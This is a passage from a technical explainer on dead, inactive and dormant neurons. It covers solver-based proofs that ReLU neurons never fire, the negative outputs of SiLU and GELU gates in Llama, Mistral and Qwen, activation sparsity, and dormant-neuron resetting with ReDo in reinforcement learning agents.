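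The switches matter more when a neuron is on for only part of the domain. Let x run from −1 to 1, and consider the pre-activation ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.6, which peaks at −0.1 when x is 0.5. Solvers usually begin with an easier problem in which s may be a fraction. At x = 0.5, fractional switches let ReLU(x) be as high as 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the maximum becomes 0.15. Because this is above zero, the solver then tries the two real settings of the switch for ReLU(x). The maximum is −0.6 with the switch off and −0.1 with it on. Both are below zero, so the neuron is dead.

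| Largest pre-activation according to | ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1.5, x from 0 to 1 | ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.6, x from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Linear programming, fractional switches | −0.5 | 0.15 |
| Mixed-integer programming | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of on/off combinations, so forty such neurons have about a trillion. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but in the worst case the solving time still grows exponentially with the number of these neurons. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) therefore starts with fast, coarse bounds and computes tighter ones only where they could help. The solver can also stop as soon as it finds an upper bound below zero, which proves the neuron dead, or an input that makes the neuron fire, which proves it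 isn't.

### How many neurons this removes

Serra and colleagues tested their method on MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 25, 50 or 100 neurons, training 31 networks for each setting. They varied the strength of an ℓ1 penalty, which adds a cost proportional to the absolute size of the weights during training. The results for layers of 100 neurons were:

| ℓ1 strength | Average accuracy | Neurons removed, first layer | Neurons removed, second layer |
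|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 18.6 | 11.1 |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 36.7 | 24.9 |

Every removed neuron was provably dead. Networks without the penalty had no provably dead neurons, so every neuron in them could fire on some allowed image. The penalty made each neuron's weights orders of magnitude smaller than its bias, so the inputs could hardly change the pre-activation, and a neuron with a negative bias stayed off whatever the image.

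The earlier method solved a separate optimisation problem for each neuron and took about seven minutes on average to check a network with layers of 100 neurons. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) replaced these problems with a single one. One input is enough to show that a neuron can fire, so they first run the training set through the network and cross off every neuron that fires. The solver then looks for an allowed input that activates as many of the remaining neurons as possible, crosses those off and repeats. When it proves that no allowed input can activate any of the neurons left, they are all dead. The same search also finds neurons that are always on, some of which the method can merge.

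The new method took about four seconds on MNIST networks of the same size, and its median speed-up on CIFAR-10 was 183-fold. This speed let the researchers test networks with two layers of 800 neurons or five layers of 100. They report that large enough MNIST networks could lose about 20% of their neurons and 40% of their connections while matching the accuracy of networks trained without the penalty.

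The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for CIFAR-10, up to 56% of connections removed, with a penalty that "does not worsen accuracy". That figure matches networks with two layers of 100 neurons, which lost 31% of their neurons, but their average accuracy was 53.6%, against 54.3% without the penalty. In the CIFAR-10 settings where average accuracy did not fall, the method removed at most 22.3% of neurons and 32% of connections. These shares may include merged neurons as well as dead ones.

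The running time also rose steeply in some cases. For MNIST networks with two layers of 800 neurons, it rose from about 38 seconds without the penalty to about 1,300 seconds with a moderate one. On CIFAR-10, four of five networks with five layers of 100 neurons reached the three-hour limit at one penalty strength.

Dead neurons can have large weights. Serra and colleagues compared their method with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights first. Some of the connections their method removed had weights so large that magnitude pruning would have kept them until it had removed 99% of the network.

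### What a proof adds to a sample

Ablating a provably dead neuron won't change the network's output on any test set from the domain the proof covers, so the null result is uninformative. A researcher can also ablate all the provably dead neurons at once, because removing one doesn't affect the others. This isn't safe with neurons that were only silent on a sample.

For inputs of the same kind, though, a sample can be a good guide. Serra and colleagues also tried skipping the solver and relying on the training images alone. In their MNIST classifiers, 31.93% of neurons were always off or always on across those images. Only 1.16% of these neurons changed state on the test images.

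The proof is stricter than a test on handwritten digits because it covers every possible arrangement of pixels, including random static. A neuron that doesn't fire on any digit may still fire on static, and if it does, the solver can't certify it as dead. Serra and colleagues tried restricting total brightness to between 15 and 320, the range they observed in MNIST. This excludes most static, which has a total brightness of about 392. Narrowing the domain like this can make more neurons provably dead, but the proof then covers fewer inputs.

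Samples can also miss very small regions. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, built a network in which an ablation seemed to remove a skill. The skill was absent at all 40,401 points of a grid and at 300 random inputs, but a solver found it intact in a band 0.0006 wide. They also searched ordinary trained networks and found three similar cases, all with four or five inputs. The surviving regions made up less than 1.5 millionths of the domain. Regions this small barely affect an average over ordinary test data, but they could matter if someone is searching for an input that brings the skill back.

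### The margin against weight edits

The size of the largest pre-activation also shows how far someone can change a neuron's incoming weights before it fires. Suppose that the pre-activation on input x is −m. Adding a vector δ to the incoming weights changes it by δ·x, which is at most the length of δ times the length of x. The neuron therefore stays silent on that input if

|δ| < m / |x|

For the two-input neuron above, z is −0.2 on the input (1, 0), which has length 1, so any weight change shorter than 0.2 leaves the neuron silent there. On (1, 1), z is −1.2 and the input's length is about 1.41, so the limit is about 0.85. The limit for the whole domain is the smallest limit over all inputs, which here is the 0.2 at (1, 0).

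Raising the first weight by 0.3 revives this neuron. Its maximum becomes 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and it fires on inputs near (1, 0). Lowering the first weight by 0.3 is a change of the same size, but it reduces z further, so the neuron stays dead. The limit is the largest size of change that is safe in every direction, and many larger changes are safe too.

In a later layer, the same limit applies only to edits to the neuron's own incoming weights. An edit earlier in the network changes the neuron's input x instead. By the same argument, the neuron still outputs zero if x moves by less than m divided by the length of the neuron's weight vector.

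A margin also protects against rounding error. Uddin and colleagues note that their proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. In their small models the discrepancy is about 10⁻¹³, so a proof with a larger margin than that also holds for the program that runs.

### How far the bounds reach in transformers

Interval bounds generally get looser with depth, because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's ranges. The neuron that computed h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 was dead, but its interval maximum was 0.5. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies that neuron's output by 4 and adds a bias of −1, its interval maximum is 1, but its true pre-activation is always −1.

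The linear constraints above cannot exactly represent two steps in attention. The first computes scores as products of two vectors that both depend on the input, and the second uses softmax to turn those scores into weights that sum to 1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives both steps as reasons why transformers are harder to verify than older networks.

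In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) prove that their bound on the softmax step is the tightest possible using only a separate range for each score. A tighter bound must use information about how the scores vary together, or how they relate to the vectors that attention averages. They tested the bound on small image classifiers with attention.

Uddin and colleagues certify what an edit does over a whole region of inputs. Their exact solver handles a transformer only if its attention uses simple thresholds. For transformers with ordinary softmax and LayerNorm, they use looser bounds. All their networks are small.

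Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply certification to pretrained language models. They check whether an attention head's main target stays the same when every entry of a prompt's token embeddings can change by a small amount. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. Each sample took about 2,700 seconds. Beyond the first layer, they replace part of the proven error bound with a sampled estimate multiplied by a safety factor, so these results are not strict proofs. The results also concern attention patterns, not whether a neuron stays off.

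Using such results to interpret an ablation raises another problem, because text consists of discrete tokens. Zhang and colleagues put their usual perturbation at 3–7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, so the region around a prompt contains no other prompt of the same length. Covering different texts would require a much larger region, which would make the bounds much looser. Most of that region would also correspond to no text, so a neuron could fail the check because of inputs that can never occur.

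LayerNorm does allow one crude check that covers all text. Before its learned scale and shift, it produces d numbers whose squares add up to at most d, whatever the prompt and however deep the layer. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to stop their bounds from growing with depth. In a model that applies LayerNorm just before the feed-forward block, as most of the OPT models do, it follows that a neuron's pre-activation is at most

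c + √d·|v|

where v is the neuron's weight vector with each entry multiplied by LayerNorm's scale, and c is the bias plus the contribution of the shift. If this is zero or below, the neuron cannot fire on any text.

Few neurons are likely to pass this check, because with d = 4,096, c must be at or below −64 times the length of v. If the normalised input pointed in a random direction, the pre-activation would typically differ from c by only about the length of v. A neuron with c at −10 times that length would almost never fire on such inputs, but it would still fail the check. The check takes little enough compute to run on every silent neuron in OPT, and any that passed could not be detectors for rare strings. For the rest, the evidence that they cannot fire would still be their silence on the sample.

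## Neurons that are off but not at zero in Llama, Mistral and Qwen

Llama, Mistral and Qwen use SiLU, so counting exact zeros can't identify their inactive neurons. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that 94.8% of the values after the nonlinearity were exactly zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ReLU, compared with 0.0002% when the model was trained with SiLU. According to *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026), SiLU layers perform better, while training from scratch with ReLU risks permanently dead neurons.

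A neuron in these models can still be "off" in a looser sense, with a negative pre-activation and usually a small output. The chance that ablating it gives a null result depends on how large its output is while it is off.

### GELU, SiLU and the gate

SiLU and GELU, a similar function, both multiply the pre-activation z by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

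Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. When z is large and positive, the multiplier is close to 1 and both functions behave like ReLU. When z is very negative, the multiplier shrinks faster than z grows in magnitude, so the output is close to zero. When z is moderately negative, the output is below zero, with a minimum near −0.170 for GELU and −0.278 for SiLU.

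| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.170 | −0.241 |
| −1.28 | 0 | −0.128 | −0.278 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −6 | 0 | −0.000000006 | −0.015 |

The ReLU neuron from the first section had pre-activations between −3.1 and −0.8 on the whole test set, and most edits to it did nothing. If it used SiLU instead, its activation would lie between −0.278 and −0.134. Zero ablation would add between 0.134u and 0.278u at every position, where u is the neuron's outgoing weights. Multiplying u by ten would subtract between 1.2u and 2.5u. The gradient for the outgoing weights would also be nonzero, so fine-tuning could change them directly.

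Most current language models have gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. One set produces a pre-activation, which goes through SiLU or GELU to give the gate. The other produces an ordinary weighted sum, called the up-projection. The neuron's activation is the gate multiplied by the up-projection. Researchers call the gate closed when its pre-activation is zero or below.

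Whether the gate is open or closed doesn't determine how much the neuron writes, because the gate value is multiplied by the up-projection, which has no fixed limit and can also be close to zero. A closed gate at −0.278 with an up-projection of 12 gives an activation of −3.3, while an open gate at 1.8 with an up-projection of 0.01 gives an activation of 0.018.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that closing the gate also reverses the sign of the neuron's output. One of their examples is a neuron whose up-projection detects the direction for "review" as the next word and whose outgoing weights point the same way. This neuron strengthens "review" in the residual stream when the gate is open and weakens it when the gate is slightly negative.

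### Removing only the negative values

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether language models use these negative values. They focused on what they call Wasserstein neurons, whose pre-activations are distributed least like a bell curve. To find them, they ran the WikiText 2 test set through a model and recorded each neuron's pre-activation at every token, using the gate's pre-activation in gated models. They rescaled each neuron's values to mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the Wasserstein distance to a standard bell curve, which measures how far the values would have to move to match the curve. They typically selected the 1% of neurons in each layer with the largest distance.

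These neurons tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs, a property the researchers call entanglement. They measured entanglement separately, by comparing pairs of inputs, and the two rankings largely agreed. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 67% to 83% of the neurons in the top 1% on either measure were in the top 1% on both.

The intervention replaces a chosen neuron's pre-activation z with max(z, 0) just before the nonlinearity. Since SiLU(0) is 0, this zero-ablates the neuron only at tokens where z is negative. If negative values had no effect, the model would predict text as well as before.

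Kong and colleagues did this to the most entangled 2% of neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and perplexity doubled. In Qwen3 8B, doubling perplexity took 5% of the neurons in each layer. As a first control, they applied the same edit to equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons, and perplexity rose far less.

The second control tests whether the edit does a particular kind of damage or just makes the model worse in general. Kong and colleagues edited the least entangled neurons in each layer, adding more until perplexity matched that from editing the most entangled 1%. This took about 20% of the neurons in Qwen, 35–40% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. In Llama, 1% is 143 neurons per layer and 40% is about 5,700.

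They then compared the edited models on two grammar tests, BLiMP and TSE. Both use pairs of nearly identical sentences, and the model scores a point when it gives the grammatical one the higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%. They also ran eight benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, reading and truthfulness. The table shows the change from the unedited model in percentage points.

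| Model | Neurons edited in each layer | BLiMP | TSE | Average of the eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Most entangled 1% | −3.7 | −29.2 | about −4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Least entangled 40% | +0.3 | +1.5 | about −11 |
| Mistral 7B | Most entangled 1% | −5.4 | −30.0 | about −1 |
| Mistral 7B | Least entangled 50% | −0.5 | +2.6 | about −8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Most entangled 1% | −1.9 | −6.2 | about −2 |
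| Qwen3 8B | Least entangled 20% | −1.2 | −2.4 | about −2 |

Editing a random 1% of neurons moved the grammar scores by at most 0.3 points. In Llama and Mistral, editing the most entangled 1% lowered the TSE score to about 55%, close to chance, though BLiMP fell by only a few points. The evidence that these neurons play a special role in grammar is much weaker in Qwen, where the grammar scores fell less and both edits lowered the other benchmark scores by about the same amount.

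These results show that a neuron with a negative pre-activation can still affect the output. The edit changed only values that ReLU would have set to zero, and it nearly eliminated one grammatical skill in two models. But the results don't show that the negative values of a typical neuron matter much. The random control had little effect, and Kong and colleagues chose neurons with unusual distributions, which in these models are unusual mainly on the negative side. The negative values of ordinary neurons do have a combined effect, though, since removing them from 40% of the neurons in Llama lowered scores on the other benchmarks by about 11 points.

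One neuron in Pythia 1.4B, an older model that uses GELU without gates, can carry information while it is off. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of similar inputs for which the neuron had very different pre-activations. Most of the tokens involved were grammatical words such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative. GELU turns a mildly negative value into about −0.1 and a very negative one into almost zero, so later layers can still distinguish the two tokens.

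Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of the negative outputs instead of removing them. Reversing it in the most entangled 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, far more than removal did. They conclude that the sign carries essential information. However, part of the extra damage may come from the size of the edit, since replacing a negative output a with −a changes it by 2a, while replacing it with 0 changes it by only a.

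### Many closed gates together

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found that 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a typical token in ten gated models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They also measured how a feed-forward block responds to a small vector added to the residual stream. On average over directions, the block cancelled 15% to 46% of the added vector. The response varied widely between directions, and the blocks amplified the vector in a fifth to a third of them.

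At least 59% of this average opposition came from closed neurons whose outgoing weights point in roughly the same direction as their up-projection weights. Such a neuron strengthens the direction it reads when its gate is open, but subtracts a little of it when the gate is closed. These subtractions add up because so many neurons make them. With a ReLU gate, this group would contribute exactly zero.

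Dam and Gopalakrishnan also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of its nonlinearity. Before this training, the contributions of consecutive layers in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to oppose each other, with an average cosine of −0.184. Removing the negative part raised the cosine to 0.021, while the same amount of further training with the nonlinearity unchanged left it at −0.170. The removal also increased loss by 0.165 nats, or perplexity by about 18%, even though the weights could adjust during training.

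Yet small models (51 million parameters) trained without the negative region reached about the same loss as ordinary ones, though only two training runs tested this. A network seems able to do without negative gate values if it trains without them from the start. The damage from removing them later shows that the trained network had come to rely on them, and an ablation can measure that reliance.

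### Silent on one example, silent on all

Neurons that are off on one prompt are often on for the next. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) recorded neuron activations in the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B on the same questions in ten languages. They call a neuron "non-activated" on an example if its activation is zero or below at the last prompt token in all ten translations. BLOOMZ uses GELU, so these neurons still output a value between −0.17 and 0.

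In one of the researchers' tasks, which has 348 items asking for the capitals of countries, fewer than 10% of the non-activated neurons stayed non-activated on every example. When they checked every token of a prompt instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% stayed non-activated throughout.

A single example is weak evidence for the same reason a small sample of text was for OPT. If a neuron is off on 75% of examples, independently each time, it has about a 10% chance of being off on eight in a row. To have the same chance of being off on all 348, it must be off on about 99.3% of examples.

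Exact zeros behave similarly. In OPT-66B, the ReLU model with thousands of dead neurons per layer, *Polar Sparsity* (2025) counted the neurons that fire on at least one of several texts processed together. The count grows with the number of texts, quickly in the later layers and slowly in the early ones, where under 1% of neurons fire on an average token. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) set small activations to zero in other models and found that the more activations it removed, the less the sets that remained overlapped from one input to another.

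Wang and colleagues also set the non-activated neurons to zero and measured accuracy. This would have changed nothing if those neurons had already been at zero and the edit had applied only where they had been checked. On XNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, about 77% of the neurons were non-activated, and zeroing them lowered English accuracy from 53.8% to 36.6%. Zeroing a random 75% lowered it to 36.0%. On a question-answering task, zeroing the non-activated neurons did less damage than zeroing a random 75%, but it still lowered English accuracy from 96.2% to 36.1%, compared with 11.1% for the random set.

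These drops may not come entirely from GELU's small negative outputs. The classification covers only the last token, and a neuron that is off there may be strongly on at earlier tokens. If the edit also applied to those tokens, it removed large positive values as well.

### Measuring how much a neuron writes

"Never fires" is a poor test for SiLU and GELU neurons, but a researcher can measure the size of what the neuron writes. At each position where she plans to edit, she takes the absolute value of the activation, multiplies it by the length of the outgoing weight vector, and divides by the length of the residual stream:

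ρ = |a|·|u| / |r|

The largest ρ over the evaluation set is the neuron's largest contribution relative to the residual stream it is added to. For a gated neuron, the activation a is the product of the gate and the up-projection. If the activation is −3.3, the outgoing weights have length 0.6 and the residual stream has length 200 (illustrative figures), ρ is about 1%.

She should compute the ratio at each position before taking the maximum. Dividing the largest activation by the average length of the residual stream could make ρ far too small, because the few tokens with massive activations inflate the average.

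Dividing by the stream's length makes sense because Llama, Mistral and Qwen rescale the stream to a standard size before each block uses it. If the stream has d entries and a later neuron has incoming weights v, including the normalisation's scale factors, removing a small write changes that neuron's pre-activation by at most about √d·ρ·|v|. If the write points in a random direction, the typical change is only about ρ·|v|. With d = 4,096 and ρ = 1%, the change is at most about 0.64|v| and typically about 0.01|v|. A small ρ therefore makes a null result likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a later neuron's incoming weights may align with the write's direction.

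Engineers use similar measures to decide which activations a model can skip to run faster. *WINA* (2025) ranks activations by their absolute value times the length of the matching weight column, and argues that this gives a smaller expected error than ranking by activation alone. Wang and colleagues' contribution score divides the same product by its total for all neurons in the layer, so a neuron can score high even in a layer that writes very little. On XNLI, the non-activated neurons had a large combined score because there were so many of them.

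*Activation Sparsity with Weight Approximation for Faster LLM Decoding on Offloaded Weights* (2026) notes that the total error from removing many neurons at once depends on the directions of the omitted weight columns, so the sizes of the neurons' writes aren't enough to predict it. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have a ρ of 0.1%. Their writes add up to about 10% of the stream's length if their directions are unrelated, but ten times its length if they all point the same way. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's study of closed neurons shows that small writes can combine systematically.

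A neuron with a large ρ can still be easy to replace if it always writes nearly the same vector, like the unit in the first section that is always at 3. *R-Sparse* (2025) similarly reports that the contribution of a layer's small-magnitude inputs can be converted into constant biases.

### How many small activations a model can lose

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many small activations a model can lose before accuracy falls. At each token, they kept just enough of a layer's largest values to make up a set fraction of the sum of absolute values, and zeroed the rest. They then looked for the highest share of zeros at which the model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy, averaged over nine benchmarks. They tested the full activations and the gate values separately.

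| Model | Activations it can lose | Gate values it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 37.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 53.0% |

Larger models generally tolerated more. The method chooses a new set of neurons to drop at every token, and a neuron that it drops at one token may be among the largest at the next. The figures therefore do not mean that half the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B can be removed from the model.

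The gate figures also show that a closed gate is not always off. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, at least 62% of gates are closed at a typical token, but only 34% of gate values could be zeroed before accuracy fell below the limit, because many closed gates have values near SiLU's minimum rather than near zero.

Judging by the gate alone also ignores the up-projection. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) describes CATS, a method that zeroes every gate value whose absolute size is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, CATS would drop a gate of 0.04 with an up-projection of 12, which gives an activation of 0.48, and keep a gate of 0.3 with an up-projection of 0.01, which gives 0.003. The same paper found that zeroing the same share of values can distort the output of some layers more than others,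 so a single percentage for the whole model hides these differences.

The tolerable share also varied by task, so Szatkowski and colleagues doubt that thresholds tuned on one dataset will carry over to others. The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason. Seven of their nine are among the eight non-grammatical benchmarks that Kong and colleagues used. In Mistral, removing the negative values of the most entangled 1% of neurons lowered the average of those eight by only about one point, while TSE fell by 30. A model could nearly meet the 99% criterion and still have lost most of its ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones on TSE.

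## Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning agents

The language models in the previous sections trained on a fixed task, predicting the next token of existing text. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, and the values its network has to predict keep changing during training. In these networks, the number of dormant neurons tends to grow as training continues.

The standard example is DQN, an agent that learns to play Atari games from the screen. For each screen, its network estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It stores its experience and trains on random batches of it. The target for each estimate is the reward the agent received plus the value of the next screen, as estimated by a slightly older copy of the network, so the targets change as the network learns. The replay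 ratio is the number of training updates per step of play. DQN's default is 0.25, or one update every four steps.

### A score for dormant neurons

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked inactive neurons in DQN and two other agents. They average the absolute value of a neuron's activation over a batch of inputs, then divide by the layer's average of the same quantity:

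s = (average |a| for this neuron) / (average |a| over all neurons in the layer)

A neuron is τ-dormant if s is at or below a threshold τ. With τ = 0, only neurons that output zero for every input in the batch are dormant, so they are dead on that batch. Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 to study how dormancy arises, and mostly used 0.025 or 0.1 when resetting neurons.

The paper describes the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but by its formula they average 1. If they summed to 1, the average score in DQN's last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons, would be about 0.002, and a neuron nearly 13 times as active as the average would count as dormant at the threshold τ = 0.025. Timo Klein's *Recycling dormant neurons*, a reimplementation of the method, divides by the layer's mean, as the formula requires, so the threshold means the same in layers of any size.

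The percentage of dead neurons in DQN rose steadily during training on Atari games. It also rose in DrQ(ε), an agent designed to learn Atari games from less play, and in SAC, which controls simulated robots. At higher replay ratios, DQN had more dormant neurons and scored worse. Making its layers two or four times as wide hardly changed the percentage.

Cutting the learning rate to a quarter at a high replay ratio reduced the number of dormant neurons and improved scores, which fits the explanation that overly large updates kill ReLU neurons, but many neurons still went dormant. Sokar and colleagues also tried leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so an inactive neuron still gets a small gradient. Dormancy fell only slightly, so a complete loss of gradient can't be the whole explanation.

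### Why neurons go dormant

Sokar and colleagues suspected that the moving targets in reinforcement learning cause neurons to go dormant. To test this outside reinforcement learning, they trained an image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for 100 passes through the data. The number of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed correct throughout, but rose when they reshuffled the labels every 20 passes, with a sharp jump at each reshuffle.

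Shuffled labels have nothing to do with the pictures, so the network in that experiment may have lost neurons because random labels are hard to fit, not because the labels changed. A second experiment makes this less likely. The researchers trained DQN agents on a fixed collection of recorded play, so that the inputs no longer depended on what the agent did. Dormant neurons still accumulated, so changing inputs were not necessary for dormancy. When the researchers also replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones, the number of dormant neurons fell, which means random targets were not enough to cause dormancy.

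Dormant neurons also seemed to stay dormant. In the last hidden layer, the overlap between the currently dormant neurons and those that had been dormant earlier increased during training. The researchers measured this overlap by dividing the number of neurons common to both sets by the size of the smaller set.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may not fall when neurons revive. If 40 of 100 dormant neurons revive and no others become dormant, all 60 currently dormant neurons were in the earlier set, so the overlap is 100%. Pruning is a better test of whether revival matters.

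### Pruning dormant neurons

As they trained DQN agents, Sokar and colleagues removed every neuron they found to be dormant. These agents performed as well as unpruned ones. SAC agents also kept their performance when the researchers pruned dormant neurons every 200,000 steps.

Part of this result was certain in advance, because removing a dead neuron can't change the output on the batch where it is dead. But Sokar and colleagues measured how well the agents played after much more training, and by then the pruned agents could have fallen behind. A pruned neuron might have revived and become useful if it had been left in, or it might already have been firing on important screens that were missing from the batch. They predicted that the pruned agents would not fall behind, because they expected dormant neurons to stay dormant.

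Another of their experiments shows that the agents were sensitive to losing neurons. Instead of removing dormant neurons, the researchers reset the same number of otherFneurons, which removes a neuron's existing contribution, as pruning does. Performance collapsed whether they chose the neurons at random or took those with the highest scores.

The pruning result is evidence that dormant neurons, if left alone, don't become important to the agent. It doesn't prove that none revived. Sokar and colleagues cite work in which agents lost up to 90% of their weights with little effect on performance, so pruning a few revived neurons might not have made a noticeable difference.

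A layer can be necessary even when most of its neurons are dormant. Suppose 300 of the 512 neurons in DQN's last hidden layer are dormant. Pruning all 300 changes nothing because the other 212 provide all of the output layer's input. If a researcher ablates the whole layer, the output layer receives only zeros, its estimates no longer depend on the screen, and the agent always prefers the same action. Ablating a small random sample can also mislead her. If she ablates five neurons chosen at random, she has about a 7% chance of picking only dormant ones and seeing no effect.

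The result also doesn't mean that the agent would learn just as well in a permanently smaller network. Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN network with many dormant neurons to imitate a better agent. Its performance got worse over time, while a newly initialised network kept improving. Dormancy may not be the only reason, since a long-trained network differs from a new one in other ways. For example, *SingularClip* (2026) describes how gradients shrink in proportion as weights grow during training, which can eventually stall learning.

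In *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) found that pruning can help if the network also gains new connections. Their agents start with 20% of the full network and add the connections that would receive the largest gradients. Removing fully dormant neurons after each round of growth improved performance further. Those neurons contributed nothing, and removing them freed capacity for more connections that the agent could use.

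### Resetting neurons with ReDo

Sokar and colleagues' own remedy, ReDo, makes dormant neurons usable again. In their DQN experiments, it runs every 1,000 steps:

1. Run a batch of 64 stored inputs through the network and compute every neuron's score.
2. For each neuron with a score at or below τ, replace the incoming weights with new random ones, drawn as at the start of training.
3. Set the same neuron's outgoing weights to zero.
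4. Continue ordinary training.

With τ = 0, the reset leaves the network's output unchanged on the batch. Before the reset, the neuron's activation is zero, so it contributes 0·u to the next layer, where u is its outgoing weights. Afterward, the neuron may have a new activation a′, but its outgoing weights are zero, so its contribution a′·0 is still zero. When the researchers gave the outgoing weights random values instead, the reset changed the output and the agents did worse.

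The neuron can now learn again. Its outgoing weights can change as soon as it fires, but the gradient for its incoming weights is scaled by the outgoing weights, so it stays at zero until those weights are no longer zero.

Klein found that the optimizer's state also needs resetting. DQN's optimizer, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients. These averages start at zero, and Adam corrects for this using a count of the updates so far. According to Klein's notes, if the averages are reset but the count is not, the next updates immediately kill neurons again. The arithmetic supports this, since with Adam's usual settings and a steady gradient, the first update would be about three times too large and some later ones more than six times too large.

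The output is certain to stay the same only on the 64 inputs in the batch. By the calculation used for OPT, a neuron that is silent on 64 independent inputs could still fire on nearly 5% of all inputs, and the reset would remove its contribution on those inputs. Sokar and colleagues found about the same percentage of dormant neurons with batches of 32, 64, 256 and 1,024. This suggests that few neurons were silent on the smaller batches but fired on the larger ones, though even a batch of 1,024 can miss neurons that fire on fewer than one input in a thousand.

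On 17 Atari games, ReDo prevented the collapse in performance at high replay ratios and did better than weight decay or periodic resets of the last hidden layer. The best threshold at high replay ratios was 0.1 rather than zero, even though resetting neurons that are still slightly active changes the output. ReDo did not improve SAC with networks of the usual size, perhaps because they had more neurons than the tasks required. At half the width, the average return on one robot task was 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without, but the results varied too much between runs for this difference to be strong evidence of a benefit.

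### A neuron that fires on one input in a thousand

The dormancy score is an average, so a neuron that rarely fires but has a large effect when it does can count as dormant. Suppose a neuron outputs 20 on one input in a thousand and zero on all the others. Its average activation is 20/1,000 = 0.02. If the average for the layer is 1, the neuron's score is 0.02, so it is dormant at τ = 0.025. Yet on the input where it fires, zero ablation removes 20u.

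Ablating a neuron with a low average activation can still change what the agent does. Suppose each unit of the neuron's activation adds 0.05 to the estimated value of jumping. On a screen where its activation is 20, the neuron adds 1.0. If jumping is ahead of the next-best action by 0.6 on that screen, ablating the neuron makes the agent choose the other action. The ablation changes the estimate for jumping by only 0.001 on average across all inputs.

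The rarer the firing, the larger the activation can be without raising the score above the threshold. For a layer with an average of 1, the limits are:

| The neuron fires on | Largest firing value that counts as dormant at τ = 0.025 | At τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 250 | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold to zero would not protect such a neuron from ReDo. The neuron has a 94% chance of firing on none of the 64 inputs in a batch, and its measured score is then exactly zero. If it fires on one of them, its measured average is 20/64, or about 0.31, and ReDo would not reset it at any of the thresholds Sokar and colleagues used. With a check every 1,000 steps, ReDo would almost certainly reset it before long.

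The pruning result suggests that such neurons were uncommon or unimportant in the agents that Sokar and colleagues tested, at least among neurons that were silent on the whole batch. It doesn't rule them out in other networks. For example, many of OPT's token detectors fire on only a handful of tokens.

*Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) proposes tracking how often each neuron fires instead of its average activation. This is useful for studying how an agent uses its neurons, but the neuron in the example would look even less active by this measure, with a firing rate of 0.1%. To find out whether ablation can change the output, a researcher should look at the neuron's largest activation on her evaluation set.

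The score also depends on the rest of the layer. If 99 neurons each have an average activation of 1 and the hundredth has an average of 5,000, the layer's average is about 51. Each of the 99 then scores about 0.02 and counts as dormant at τ = 0.025, even though the hundredth neuron doesn't affect their activations.

### Measuring gradients instead of activations

In *Measure gradients, not activations!*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that for an agent that has to keep learning, a neuron's ability to change matters more than its current activation. They identify three features of newer networks that make activation scores an unreliable measure of that ability.

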